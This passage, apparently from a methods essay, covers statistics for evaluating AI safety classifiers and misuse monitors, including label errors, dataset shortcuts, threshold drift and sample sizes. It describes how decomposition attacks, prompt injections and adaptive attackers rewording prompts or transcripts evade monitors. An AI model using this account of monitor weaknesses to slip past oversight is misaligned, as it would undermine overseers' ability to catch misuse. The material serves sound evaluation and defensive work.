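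Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance, with 0 for none and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.66 for these two people. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, the kappa between GPT-4o and human labellers was 0.71 for harmful instructions but 0.56 for ambiguous prompts. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 between people labelling borderline prompts, which were chosen because a strong guard model had misclassified them. These results support the suspicion that labels are least reliable where the classifier is also more likely to make mistakes.

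Automated labels are no more consistent. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of language models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of samples from BeaverTails, a public safety data set. At least one model in a pair must be wrong about each disputed sample, so their average error rate is at least 5–10%, which is enough to ruin the main example. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), pairwise kappas among three guard models ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. The disagreements also varied by subject. ShieldGemma flagged far fewer responses about cyberattacks and financial crime than the other two models did, but more about chemical and radiological weapons. Labels from one such model would therefore distort the AUC differently in each harm category.

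### Correcting for an imperfect reference standard

Medical researchers have the same problem when the definitive test for a disease is too invasive or expensive, and they have to judge a new test against an imperfect one. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis*, treat each labelled group as a mixture of truly healthy and truly diseased people and recover the two underlying distributions. For the AUC alone, the correction just reverses the formula above:

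$$\theta=0.5+\frac{\theta_{\text{obs}}-0.5}{1-e_1-e_0}.$$

Correcting an observed AUC of 0.905 for 5% label errors in each class restores it to 0.95. Mislabelled items already increase the standard error, and the correction increases it further by dividing it by 0.9. With the correction, the main example would need about 260 items per class, more than twice the original 117 but far fewer than 14,000.

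But Chang and colleagues assume that the error shares are known, for example from a separate validation study. If a laboratory estimates them by having experts recheck 200 items from each class, the uncertainty in the shares contributes a standard error of about 0.011 to the corrected AUC, in addition to about 0.015 from the evaluation itself. Meeting the target then requires more items, more rechecking or both.

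The correction also assumes that label errors are unrelated to the score once the true class is known. If the labeler and the classifier tend to make the same mistakes, this assumption fails, and the correction raises an AUC that is already too high. In the 5% example, it would raise the observed AUC from 1 to an impossible 1.025.

For a safety claim, improving the labels seems better than correcting the AUC for label errors. The experts should recheck a random sample from each class, including items on which the classifier and the label agree. Rechecking only the classifier's apparent mistakes would remove the label errors that lower the AUC and leave the ones that raise it.

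### How the benign items set the AUC

A clinical trial's eligibility rules define which patients the result applies to, and randomisation makes the two arms alike except for the treatment. An evaluation set has neither safeguard unless its designers add them. Its dangerous items often come from one source and its benign items from another, so the classes can differ in length, topic and style as well as in danger. A classifier can use any of these differences to rank the items.

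Such a shortcut can determine the whole result. In CoSafe, a collection of 1,800 conversations, the task is to distinguish attacks that build up gradually from direct ones. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) point out in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* that every gradual attack in it has three user turns, while every direct attack has one. Counting turns therefore gives an AUC of 1.0, and a classifier that ignores the text entirely could have a lower confidence limit very close to 1.

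To fix this, Mishra and colleagues wrote conversations of eight user turns each and paired the dangerous ones with benign ones on the same topics. They also built a three-turn set from 750 attacks written by people and 222 ordinary conversations. Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of about 1.0 on the synthetic conversations but 0.695 on the three-turn set, where another guard model, Qwen3Guard, had an AUC of 0.997. Matching the length removed one shortcut, but a high AUC on synthetic text still did not guarantee a high AUC on the three-turn set. A laboratory can easily check for shortcuts by using each item's length, or the number of alarming words in it, as a score and calculating the AUC of that score.

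Differences in topic are harder to remove. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes on the activations of five language models, using 100 plainly harmful requests and 100 everyday ones. On new requests of a similarly broad kind, the AUCs were between 0.996 and 0.999. They fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on 70 pairs, each containing a harmful request and a request for legitimate work on the same topic. The probes had learned to recognise dangerous subjects, which is different from recognising dangerous requests. When Schwarz trained new probes on matched pairs for three of the models, those probes could tell harmful requests from legitimate ones, so the activations did contain the necessary information.

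### The misuse monitoring benchmark

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested the same monitors against several kinds of benign transcript. Their benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of an AI agent using tools such as email and web search on a user's behalf, and covers two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that look innocent one at a time. In a prompt injection, the harmful instruction is inside a tool's output, such as an email the agent was asked to read.

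For decomposition, Pramod and colleagues took 582 harmful and 583 benign lists of requests from an earlier data set. Google's Gemma 4 wrote both the agent's replies and the tool outputs, so no real system was involved. They then made a harder version of each harmful transcript by inserting unrelated benign requests between the harmful ones. For prompt injection, they took the beginnings of recorded agent runs and had Gemma 4 continue them in different ways. In 1,881 transcripts the agent obeys the injected instruction, and in 947 it ignores it and finishes the user's task.

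The prompted monitors read each transcript step by step and return ratings from 1 to 10. The locally run monitors average five ratings at each step, and a transcript's score is the highest rating it receives. With Gemma 4 as the monitor, the AUC depended on the instructions and on the benign class:

| What the monitor rates | Decomposition, ordinary benign tasks | Injection, agent ignores it | Decomposition, refusal twins |
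|---|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation's intent | 0.960 | 0.521 | 0.586 |
| The agent's latest action, in context | 0.952 | 0.985 | 0.834 |
| Suspicious passages it has extracted | 0.953 | 0.990 | 0.895 |
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.904 | 0.921 | 0.789 |

The monitor that rates the whole conversation has the best AUC in the first column and is close to useless in the second. Both classes of injection transcript contain the same malicious instruction, and only the agent's behaviour distinguishes them, so a monitor that reacts to the instruction gives both high scores.

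The twins in the last column test the same thing for decomposition. Each copies a harmful transcript up to the first harmful step, where the agent refuses to go on. Across ten monitor models, the monitors that judge the agent's actions had AUCs of 0.76 to 0.91 against these twins. If a laboratory had planned for an AUC of 0.95 after testing on ordinary tasks, it could not reach a lower confidence limit of 0.90 with most of these monitors, however many twins it collected.

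Most benign classes are mixtures, and the AUC against a mixture is the average of the AUCs against its parts, weighted by their shares. For the monitor that rates the latest action, a benign class with a share $w$ of twins gives roughly

$$\theta=0.952\,(1-w)+0.834\,w.$$

The AUC is 0.94 with 10% twins and 0.90 with 44%, and with more it falls below the target. A laboratory could both raise its AUC and narrow its confidence interval by adding easy benign items, so it needs to set the mix of items before it calculates a sample size.

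The right benign class depends on what the monitor is for. If an attempted attack deserves a review even when the agent refuses, the twins don't belong in the benign class. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* found the same ambiguity in ordinary chat, where labels for prompts often conflicted with labels for whole interactions, mostly because a malicious prompt had received a safe response. The twins' benign label is even more doubtful when the agent refuses later. When it refuses only at the final harmful step, the AUC of the monitor that rates the latest action drops to 0.584, but the agent may already have done some harm by then.

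Some of the benchmark's labels may also be wrong. Claude Opus 5 marked where harm begins and found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 decomposition transcripts labelled harmful. If those 105 were ordinary benign items with the wrong label, even a perfect monitor would have an AUC of only 0.955. The best monitors had slightly higher AUCs, so they probably gave these transcripts higher suspicion scores than ordinary benign items, and any label errors are related to the score. A second model family marked exactly the same starting point as Claude Opus 5 in 27 of the 40 transcripts it was given. No human labelled any of them. The twins are also based on an earlier round of labels, and the later round moved the first harmful step in 294 of their 548 source transcripts.

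### Labels that stand in for the real thing

Sometimes a label is accurate but describes the wrong property. DonkeyRail is a public tool that compares an AI agent's reply with the emails the agent has read, to catch malicious instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent. Its AUC on 2,995 stored examples was 0.998. But Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, found that the labels on those examples matched the presence of one fixed phrase. An instruction can spread without that phrase, so the labels showed whether a piece of text had survived rather than whether the instruction had spread.

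Xiao tested the behaviour directly by planting a harmless instruction to do a sum. A reply counted as dangerous only if the next two agents both did the sum with new numbers. The AUC was 0.53 when Xiao compared 32 such replies with 384 legitimate ones, many of which quoted an email at the user's request. It was 0.76 when the comparison group was replies that came from the same attacks but failed to spread. The fall from 0.998 therefore combines the effects of the labels and a new population, and Xiao warns against blaming the labels for all of it. The 0.53 is also imprecise, since the two rounds behind it gave 0.41 and 0.64.

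A score's AUC on stand-in labels does not guarantee anything about its AUC for the real behaviour. Suppose a score ranks the stand-in labels perfectly, and those labels match the real behaviour in a share $a$ of cases, chosen at random from two equal classes. The AUC for the behaviour is then $a$, which can be anything from 0 to 1. A laboratory therefore has to measure $a$, or something like it, by checking the stand-in label and the real behaviour on the same items.

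### Dangerous items found by the classifier itself

Real traffic avoids many of the problems of synthetic items, but dangerous prompts are so rare in it that a laboratory may use its classifier to find them. Suppose it reviews everything that scores above a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate, keeps the confirmed dangerous items, and compares them with a random sample of ordinary traffic. Because it reviewed only items above the threshold, every dangerous item in the set scores higher than 99% of benign traffic, and the AUC is at least 0.99 however poor the classifier is.

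With normally distributed scores and equal spread in both classes, a classifier with a true AUC of 0.95 would appear to have an AUC of 0.998. If the laboratory also took its benign items from the reviewed traffic, so that the benign class consisted of false alarms, the same classifier's AUC would appear to be about 0.75. Medical statisticians call this verification bias, which arises whenever a test's result influences whose true condition doctors check. A related problem, incorporation bias, arises when the test's result influences the label itself, for instance because reviewers can see the classifier's score.

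The standard remedy is to also review a random sample of unflagged items and weight each by the inverse of its chance of selection. This works poorly when dangerous prompts are rare. If 100 of a million prompts are dangerous, the classifier above would flag about 10,000 prompts and catch 50 of the dangerous ones, leaving 50 among the other 990,000. If the laboratory reviewed 10,000 of those, it would have about a 40% chance of finding any of the missed prompts. Each one it found would count as 99, so the estimate would depend mostly on whether it found any.

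A laboratory can also look for dangerous items with other methods, such as user reports, investigations of banned accounts or a different type of classifier. Each method will miss some items, but these are less likely to be the same ones that the classifier under test misses. Using items written by a red team avoids verification bias, as long as the team doesn't discard the ones the classifier misses.

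### New models and new topics

An evaluation describes the items and the model as they were when it was run. Probes are especially vulnerable to later changes because developers update the models that probes read. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* simulated such updates by adding random noise to embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent text, while keeping the toxicity classifier that reads them fixed. The classifier's AUC fell from 0.85–0.90 to about 0.50.

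By the paper's formula, Gaussian noise of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates has a total length of about 0.6. That is large relative to the embedding's length of 1, though the paper describes it as a very small drift of about one degree. The paper also cautions that real updates may behave differently. The experiment shows that a classifier can fail completely when its inputs change, but not that a routine update would cause this. The laboratory can find out by repeating the evaluation after each update. An update may also make the threshold unsuitable, even if the AUC holds.

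Changes in wording can be enough to affect a monitor's results. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, rewrote harmful and benign requests with new phrasing, persuasive framing and jailbreak-style wrappers, and tested monitors that read the activations of 15 language models. For every model, a simple classifier based on word frequencies ranked the rewritten prompts more accurately than the original version of Latent Guard, a published activation monitor.

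New topics change the AUC through the same weighted average as a new benign class. If a fifth of next year's dangerous prompts concern a topic on which the classifier has an AUC of 0.70, and the rest are like this year's, the overall AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.90. The lower limit from this year's evaluation does not account for that drop because it applies only to the old mixture. A lower limit should therefore be published with its date, the model version and the source of the items.

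### Attackers who respond to the classifier

Evaluators can still sample from a population that changes gradually. But an attacker who can see whether a prompt was blocked will drop the versions that fail and keep the ones that work, so the distribution of dangerous items depends on the classifier.

The effect is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Suppose an attacker writes several versions of a request, all equally dangerous, and uses the one with the lowest score. If the versions' scores are independent, both classes are normal with equal spreads, and the AUC for a single version is 0.95, then:

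| Versions tried | AUC for the version used |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.44 |

An attacker who tries 100 versions of a prompt usually finds one that the classifier scores as safer than an ordinary benign prompt. Real versions of one request tend to have similar scores, so the AUC would fall more slowly, but it could fall faster if the attacker learns from each response. The classifier and the benign traffic are the same in every row, so the AUC changes only with the attacker's effort. This classifier therefore has no single AUC that an evaluation could estimate.

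An attacker's success also depends on what the attacker can change. Pramod and colleagues had a language model reword stored transcripts that a monitor had flagged, with up to five attempts each and feedback after every failure. The model escaped detection while keeping the harm in at most 5 of 40 transcripts, but it could not change the agent's actions, which the better monitors were judging. They contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of 40 attacks designed from the start to escape notice. A Claude Opus 4.6 monitor missed 20 of those attacks in all ten trials. They conclude that a good result on their benchmark is not evidence of robustness to a deliberate adversary.

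A laboratory can still give the AUC a definite meaning by fixing the attack procedure, much as a clinical trial fixes its eligibility rules. It might specify the red team's skill level, what the team sees after each attempt, and a limit of ten attempts per request. Each request then contributes one dangerous item, the final version the team chooses, and the sample size formula applies with the AUC expected after ten attempts. The lower confidence limit supports a claim only about attackers with the same skill and feedback who make at most ten attempts per request.

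## When AUC is the wrong quantity to size for

A laboratory can't tell from the AUC how many attacks its classifier will catch, even if the labels are right, the items are representative and the lower confidence limit comes out at 0.90 as planned. The AUC averages over every possible threshold, but a deployed classifier uses only one, which usually has to keep false alarms rare. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports catch rates at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% alongside AUC because most real traffic is benign, and even a modest false-positive rate can therefore make a safeguard unusable.

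### One AUC, many catch rates

Under the binormal model, the expected AUC $\theta$ and the spread ratio $B$ together determine the whole ROC curve. At a false-positive rate of $\alpha$,

$$\text{catch rate}=\Phi\left(\sqrt{1+B^2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\theta)+B\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\right).$$

With an AUC of 0.95 and equal spreads, the first term is 1.414 × 1.645, or 2.33. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the second is −2.33. They cancel, which gives the catch rate of one half mentioned earlier. Other spread ratios give very different results at the same AUC:

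| B (benign spread over dangerous) | Catch rate at 0.1% false positives | At 1% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6% | 16% | 87% |
| 1 | 22% | 50% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 75% | 88% |

At a false-positive rate of 10%, the three classifiers perform almost equally well, but at 1% one catches more than four times as many attacks as another. When benign scores are widely spread, some are very high, and a threshold high enough to avoid flagging them also misses most of the attacks. A laboratory that knows only the AUC therefore has to estimate $B$ using the methods described earlier before it can say anything about the catch rate.

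The AUC barely constrains the catch rate at a 1% false-positive rate because the part of the ROC curve to the left of that rate is a strip 0.01 wide, which can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. Without the normal model, an AUC of 0.95 is compatible with any catch rate from zero to 96% at that false-positive rate. Even an AUC of 0.99 doesn't rule out a catch rate of zero. If 1% of benign items outscore every dangerous item and the other 99% score below every dangerous item, the AUC is 0.99, but a threshold with a false-positive rate below 1% catches no dangerous items.

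*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors that read the activations of language-model agents, and found that monitors with high AUCs still missed many dangerous cases. On one data set the AUC was 0.957, yet a threshold certified to keep false positives within 5% caught only 64% of the dangerous cases. On another, the AUC was lower (0.935) but the catch rate was higher (72%). The AUCs and catch rates are only loosely comparable because they were computed over different units, but both catch rates fell short of the 80% that the study had required in advance.

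The catch rate can also fall steeply as the false-positive rate is lowered. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) ran a guard model on 105 requests that a language model had answered. The guard caught 68% of them at a false-positive rate of 10%, 62% at 5%, 45% at 2%, 24% at 1% and none at 0.1%. On probit axes, the slope is about 2.1 between the 1% and 2% points and about 0.4 between the 5% and 10% points. These slopes are rough with only 105 requests, but they differ enough that no single $B$ is likely to describe this guard. Fine-tuning the guard raised its catch rate from 24% to 89% at a false-positive rate of 1%, and from 68% to 98% at 10%.

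AUC seems to predict the catch rate better for linear probes. Shire and Kim list both the AUC and the catch rate at 1% false positives for probes on 18 combinations of model update and data set. Before the updates, one case had an AUC of 0.917 and a catch rate of 40%, and another had an AUC of 0.978 and a catch rate of 74%. The formula with $B=1$ gives catch rates of 36% and 70%. In all 18 cases, the actual catch rate was 2 to 8 percentage points above the formula's. The AUC of such a probe therefore gives a fair idea of the catch rate achievable with a well-chosen threshold, but it doesn't show whether the threshold in use stays well chosen.

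### A stable AUC and a moving threshold

In their main experiment, from November 2026, Shire and Kim set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts before the model update and left it there afterwards. No AUC changed by more than 0.0058, but the false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 cases and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, after an update from the base version of Mistral 7B to its instruction-tuned version.

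An update can raise nearly all the scores together. If benign scores are normally distributed, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. Adding 1.3 of those standard deviations to every score, dangerous and benign, preserves their order and therefore the AUC, but it puts about 15% of benign prompts above the threshold.

In all ten cases where false positives rose, the catch rate rose too. After the Mistral update it rose from 40% to 79%, so a laboratory that checked only the catch rate would have thought the probe had improved. The opposite case is more worrying for safety, because the catch rate fell from 74% to 37% after an update from one instruction-tuned Mistral version to the next, while the AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. An alarm triggered by the AUC dropping by 0.05 or falling below 0.70 did not go off in any of the 18 cases.

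How often this happens is less certain. Eight of the first nine cases failed, but only three of the second nine, whose updates Shire and Kim had selected by a rule fixed in advance. The two groups also differed in the kind of update and in how the model received the prompt, and no model had more than nine billion parameters. The repair takes little work in any case. In the first nine cases, running 1,000 stored benign prompts through the updated model and resetting the threshold brought the average false-positive rate back to within 2% of its target, with no new labels. It didn't always restore the catch rate, which for the Mistral probe was 40% before the update and 35% at the new threshold.

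A threshold can also fail because the benign prompts change. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal signals. They set thresholds to flag 5% of prompts from a curated set of instructions, then applied them to prompts real users had sent to a chatbot. One detector flagged between 12% and 27% of the real prompts, depending on the language model it was reading. Resetting the thresholds on real traffic brought false positives under control, but it exposed families of attack that the detectors mostly missed despite a high AUC.

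### The saturation floor

Some classifiers can't reach a 1% false-positive rate at any threshold that flags anything. Suppose a monitor returns ratings from 1 to 10 and gives 3% of benign items a 10. Even if it flags only the 10s, its false-positive rate is 3%.

The AUC can still be excellent. If the monitor also gives 80% of dangerous items a rating of 10 and ranks everything else perfectly, its AUC is 0.982. Software that draws the ROC curve joins the origin to the first real point with a straight line, so it would show a catch rate of 27% at 1% false positives. To achieve that in practice, the laboratory would have to flag only a random third of the items rated 10.

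*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) shows scores piling up like this, although its language models were grading solutions to mathematical problems, not looking for misuse. On a scale from 1 to 10, two Qwen models gave scores heavily concentrated near 10, while two of OpenAI's open-weight models used most of the range. In safety monitoring, the lowest achievable false-positive rate can be very high. For two of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested on prompt injection, it was 63% and 86%.

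A larger evaluation set gives a more precise estimate of the false-positive floor but doesn't lower it. Averaging several ratings of the same item can lower it if the ratings vary. If a benign item gets a 10 every time, its average is still 10, and the monitor needs different instructions or a finer scoring scale. A few hundred benign items, with no dangerous ones, are enough to check for a floor of several percent, so this is worth doing before anyone writes attack prompts.

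### Sizing for an operating point

The assurance approach works for an operating point as well as for an AUC. The laboratory fixes the threshold, then sets one target for the lower confidence limit of the catch rate and another for the upper confidence limit of the false-positive rate. Medical researchers treat the equivalent pair, sensitivity and specificity, in the same way. *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort* recommends comparing each with its own minimum and declaring success only if both pass. This rule needs no correction for making two comparisons, because a classifier whose true rate misses either target passes that target's comparison at most 2.5% of the time.

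Each limit comes from the binomial distribution, because at a fixed threshold every item is simply flagged or not. For $n_D$ dangerous items, the laboratory finds the largest number of misses $m$ that still supports the claim "the catch rate is at least $t_0$":

$$P\{\text{Binomial}(n_D,\,1-t_0)\le m\}\le 0.025.$$

The assurance is then the probability of at most $m$ misses if the classifier catches harmful items at the rate the laboratory expects. The same calculation applies to benign items, with false positives in place of misses.

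A laboratory might expect its threshold to catch 90% of dangerous items and flag 0.2% of benign ones. It wants to claim a catch rate of at least 80% and a false-positive rate of at most 1%. The two classes are independent samples, so the chance of meeting both targets is the product of the two assurances. An overall assurance of 80% therefore requires about 90% for each target.

| | Dangerous items | Benign items |
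|---|---|---|
| Expected rate | 90% caught | 0.2% flagged |
| Target | lower limit of at least 80% | upper limit of at most 1% |
| Items needed | 137 | 874 |
| Most errors that still pass | 18 misses | 3 false positives |
| Assurance | 91% | 90% |

The overall assurance is 82%. Catching 90% of positives at a false-positive rate of 0.2% is a strict requirement for a classifier. If scores are normally distributed with equal spreads in both classes, it requires an AUC of about 0.998.

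The benign items now outnumber the dangerous ones by more than six to one because the false-positive target sets its own minimum, whatever they cost. When the laboratory was sizing for an AUC, extra benign items soon stopped helping. Even with no false positives, an upper limit of 1% takes 368 benign items, 0.1% takes 3,688, and 0.01% takes nearly 37,000. The number needed is also sensitive to the expected rate. If the true false-positive rate is 0.5% rather than 0.2%, 874 benign items give an assurance of only 36%, and raising the assurance to 90% takes roughly 3,200. Averaging the assurance over a prior, as Wilson and colleagues do, is worth considering for these two rates as well.

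Existing guides tend to choose a sample size that gives a confidence interval of a set width. *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* uses exact binomial intervals for sensitivity and specificity, with total widths of 0.1 or 0.2. Those widths may suit a medical test with a specificity of 90%, but they are far too wide for a classifier that has to keep its false positive rate below 1%.

The nearest published guidance for AI is in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026). Their scanners are prompted language models that read transcripts of AI agents and look for faults in the test itself, such as an answer left in a file. They recommend about 100 confirmed positives for measuring a scanner's sensitivity (its catch rate). They calculate that if the true sensitivity is 0.85, the lower bound will be near 0.78.

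That figure assumes that the scanner's observed sensitivity equals its true sensitivity, and it rests on a normal approximation. With exact limits, a scanner tested on 100 positives can miss at most 13 if its lower limit is to reach 0.778. A scanner with a true sensitivity of 0.85 has only a 35% chance of missing that few. A laboratory that wants at least 80% assurance from 100 positives should plan on a lower limit of about 0.73.

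Mohl and colleagues also found it hard to collect 100 positives. If 10% of transcripts contain a fault, people have to read about 1,000 to find that many. To save effort, they oversampled transcripts that a scanner had flagged and reweighted the results. They still confirmed only 62 positives for one kind of fault and between 10 and 20 for each of the other three. For the kind with 10, one scanner had an estimated sensitivity of 0.74, with an interval from 0.42 to 1.00.

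A laboratory can combine the two limits into a statement about live traffic. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, uses the lower limit for the catch rate and the upper limit for the false-positive rate to calculate a cautious precision, the share of flagged items that are truly harmful. In the worked example, the targets for these limits are 80% and 1%. If one prompt in 100 is dangerous, at least about 45% of flagged prompts would be dangerous. If only one in 10,000 is dangerous, that minimum drops below 1%, and reviewers could spend nearly all their time on false alarms. Both limits hold at once in at least 95% of evaluations, so the combined figure has at least 95% confidence.

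Like the AUC calculation, this one assumes independent items. If the 137 dangerous items are variants of 20 templates, the binomial limits are too optimistic and the design effect also applies to them. It should be calculated from the correlation between flags within templates, since two prompts from one template may have quite different scores and still fall on the same side of the threshold.

### When the same data set the threshold

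The calculation above takes the threshold as given. In practice, someone usually chooses it by scoring a set of benign items and finding the value that 1% of them exceed. If the laboratory uses its evaluation set for this, the measured false-positive rate is 1% by construction, however the classifier behaves on other traffic. An upper confidence limit calculated from that rate is therefore not valid.

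The true false-positive rate of such a threshold depends on which benign items happened to be in the set. With 1,000 of them, the threshold is close to the tenth-highest score, and a handful of unusual prompts can move it. Shire and Kim dealt with this by dividing their benign prompts at random 1,000 times and averaging the results. For continuous scores, the range of likely outcomes has an exact form (a beta distribution), whatever the shape of the scores. The last column converts it into catch rates for a classifier with an AUC of 0.95 and equal spreads:

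| Benign items used | Threshold at | True false-positive rate, 95% range | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | highest score | 0.03% to 3.6% | 12% to 70% |
| 1,000 | 10th highest | 0.5% to 1.7% | 40% to 58% |
| 5,000 | 50th highest | 0.7% to 1.3% | 46% to 54% |

These ranges would remain even if the laboratory had unlimited dangerous items. When it estimates the catch rate "at 1% false positives" from one evaluation set, both sources of error add up:

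$$\operatorname{var}(\hat t)\approx\frac{t(1-t)}{n_D}+g^2\,\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n_C},$$

where $t$ is the catch rate and $g$ is the slope of the ROC curve at $\alpha$. For the same classifier at 1%, $g$ is about 15, so an error of 0.1 points in the false-positive rate moves the catch rate by 1.5 points. The main example's 117 items per class would measure the AUC with a standard error of 0.013, but the catch rate with one of about 0.14. The approximation is crude with so few benign items above the threshold, though nobody should expect a useful answer from that set anyway.

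The simplest remedy is to set the threshold on one group of benign items and check it on another. The exact limits then apply to the chosen threshold, even if its false-positive rate differs from the intended one. Even without this split, the limit for the catch rate is valid if the laboratory never looked at the dangerous items while choosing the threshold.

A laboratory can also choose a stricter threshold to allow for chance variation in the benign sample. With 1,000 benign items, setting the threshold at the fourth-highest score instead of the tenth gives about a 99% chance that the true false-positive rate is below 1%. The false-positive rate would then average about 0.4%, but the classifier in the table would catch roughly 37% of attacks, down from 50%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* reports the same tradeoff. On 762 new requests, three monitors with thresholds certified for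 a 5% false-positive rate had actual rates between 1.8% and 3.3%. An uncertified threshold aimed at 10% caught 81% of the dangerous cases, more than any certified one on that data set, but flagged 11.4% of the benign ones.

### Partial AUC as a middle course

The partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve up to the highest false-positive rate the laboratory would tolerate. Dividing it by that rate gives the average catch rate over the range. For the three classifiers with an AUC of 0.95, the average catch rate up to a 10% false-positive rate is 58% when $B$ is 2, 71% when it is 1 and 83% when it is 0.5. The partial AUC therefore distinguishes between classifiers that have the same full AUC, and the laboratory doesn't have to commit to one threshold.

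Partial AUC discards much of the data. With a 1% cap on the false positive rate and 1,000 benign items, only the ten highest-scoring benign items count, and every comparison involves one of them. A looser cap uses more items but also includes thresholds that nobody would deploy. The laboratory should fix the cap before seeing the results, because otherwise it could pick whichever value makes its classifier look best.

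Shu and Zou's variance function applies only to the full AUC, so a planner who wants an assured lower limit for a partial AUC has to simulate from pilot scores, as before. The planner needs far more benign items than usual in the pilot to describe the extreme upper tail of their scores. The partial AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, so, like the full AUC, it would not have revealed the shifts that Shire and Kim found.

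### Where AUC is still the better measure

During development there is often no threshold to evaluate. The laboratory may not have decided whether a flag will block a prompt, send it to a slower monitor or alert a reviewer, and the acceptable number of false alarms differs for each use. One classifier may also serve several products with different thresholds. The laboratory can measure AUC before settling any of this, and AUC, unlike precision, doesn't depend on the class ratio.

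The AUC can also be measured more precisely than the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, because it uses every item's full score. Suppose two classifiers have AUCs of 0.95 and 0.97, and each one's scores are equally spread in the two classes. With 117 items per class, the difference in AUC is about 1.6 standard errors. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the same classifiers detect 50% and 63% of positives, but this larger gap is only 0.9 standard errors when the threshold is also estimated from the evaluation set. Raising it to 1.6 would take roughly three times as many items. A laboratory comparing twenty probe designs on a few hundred items is therefore better off ranking them by AUC.

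Ranking by AUC can mislead if the two classifiers have different spread ratios. A classifier with an AUC of 0.95 and a $B$ of 0.5 catches 75% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, while one with an AUC of 0.97 and a $B$ of 1 catches only 63%. So AUC should be used to choose a shortlist rather than a winner. It is more reliable for ruling candidates out, because a classifier with an AUC of 0.80 can't catch more than 81% of attacks at that false-positive rate, whatever the shape of its scores.

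Tehabsim and colleagues come to a similar view. They keep AUC as a complementary measure of ranking, but recommend judging a defence by its false-positive rate on realistic traffic and its catch rate for each family of attack. Following this recommendation in the worked example would require 137 separate dangerous items for each family, or 1,644 for an evaluation covering twelve families, although all the families could share the same 874 benign items. A laboratory that can't do this for every candidate can use AUC to narrow the field. It can then test the classifier it means to deploy at its operating point, using its best dangerous items, which nobody has used to choose the classifier or its threshold.
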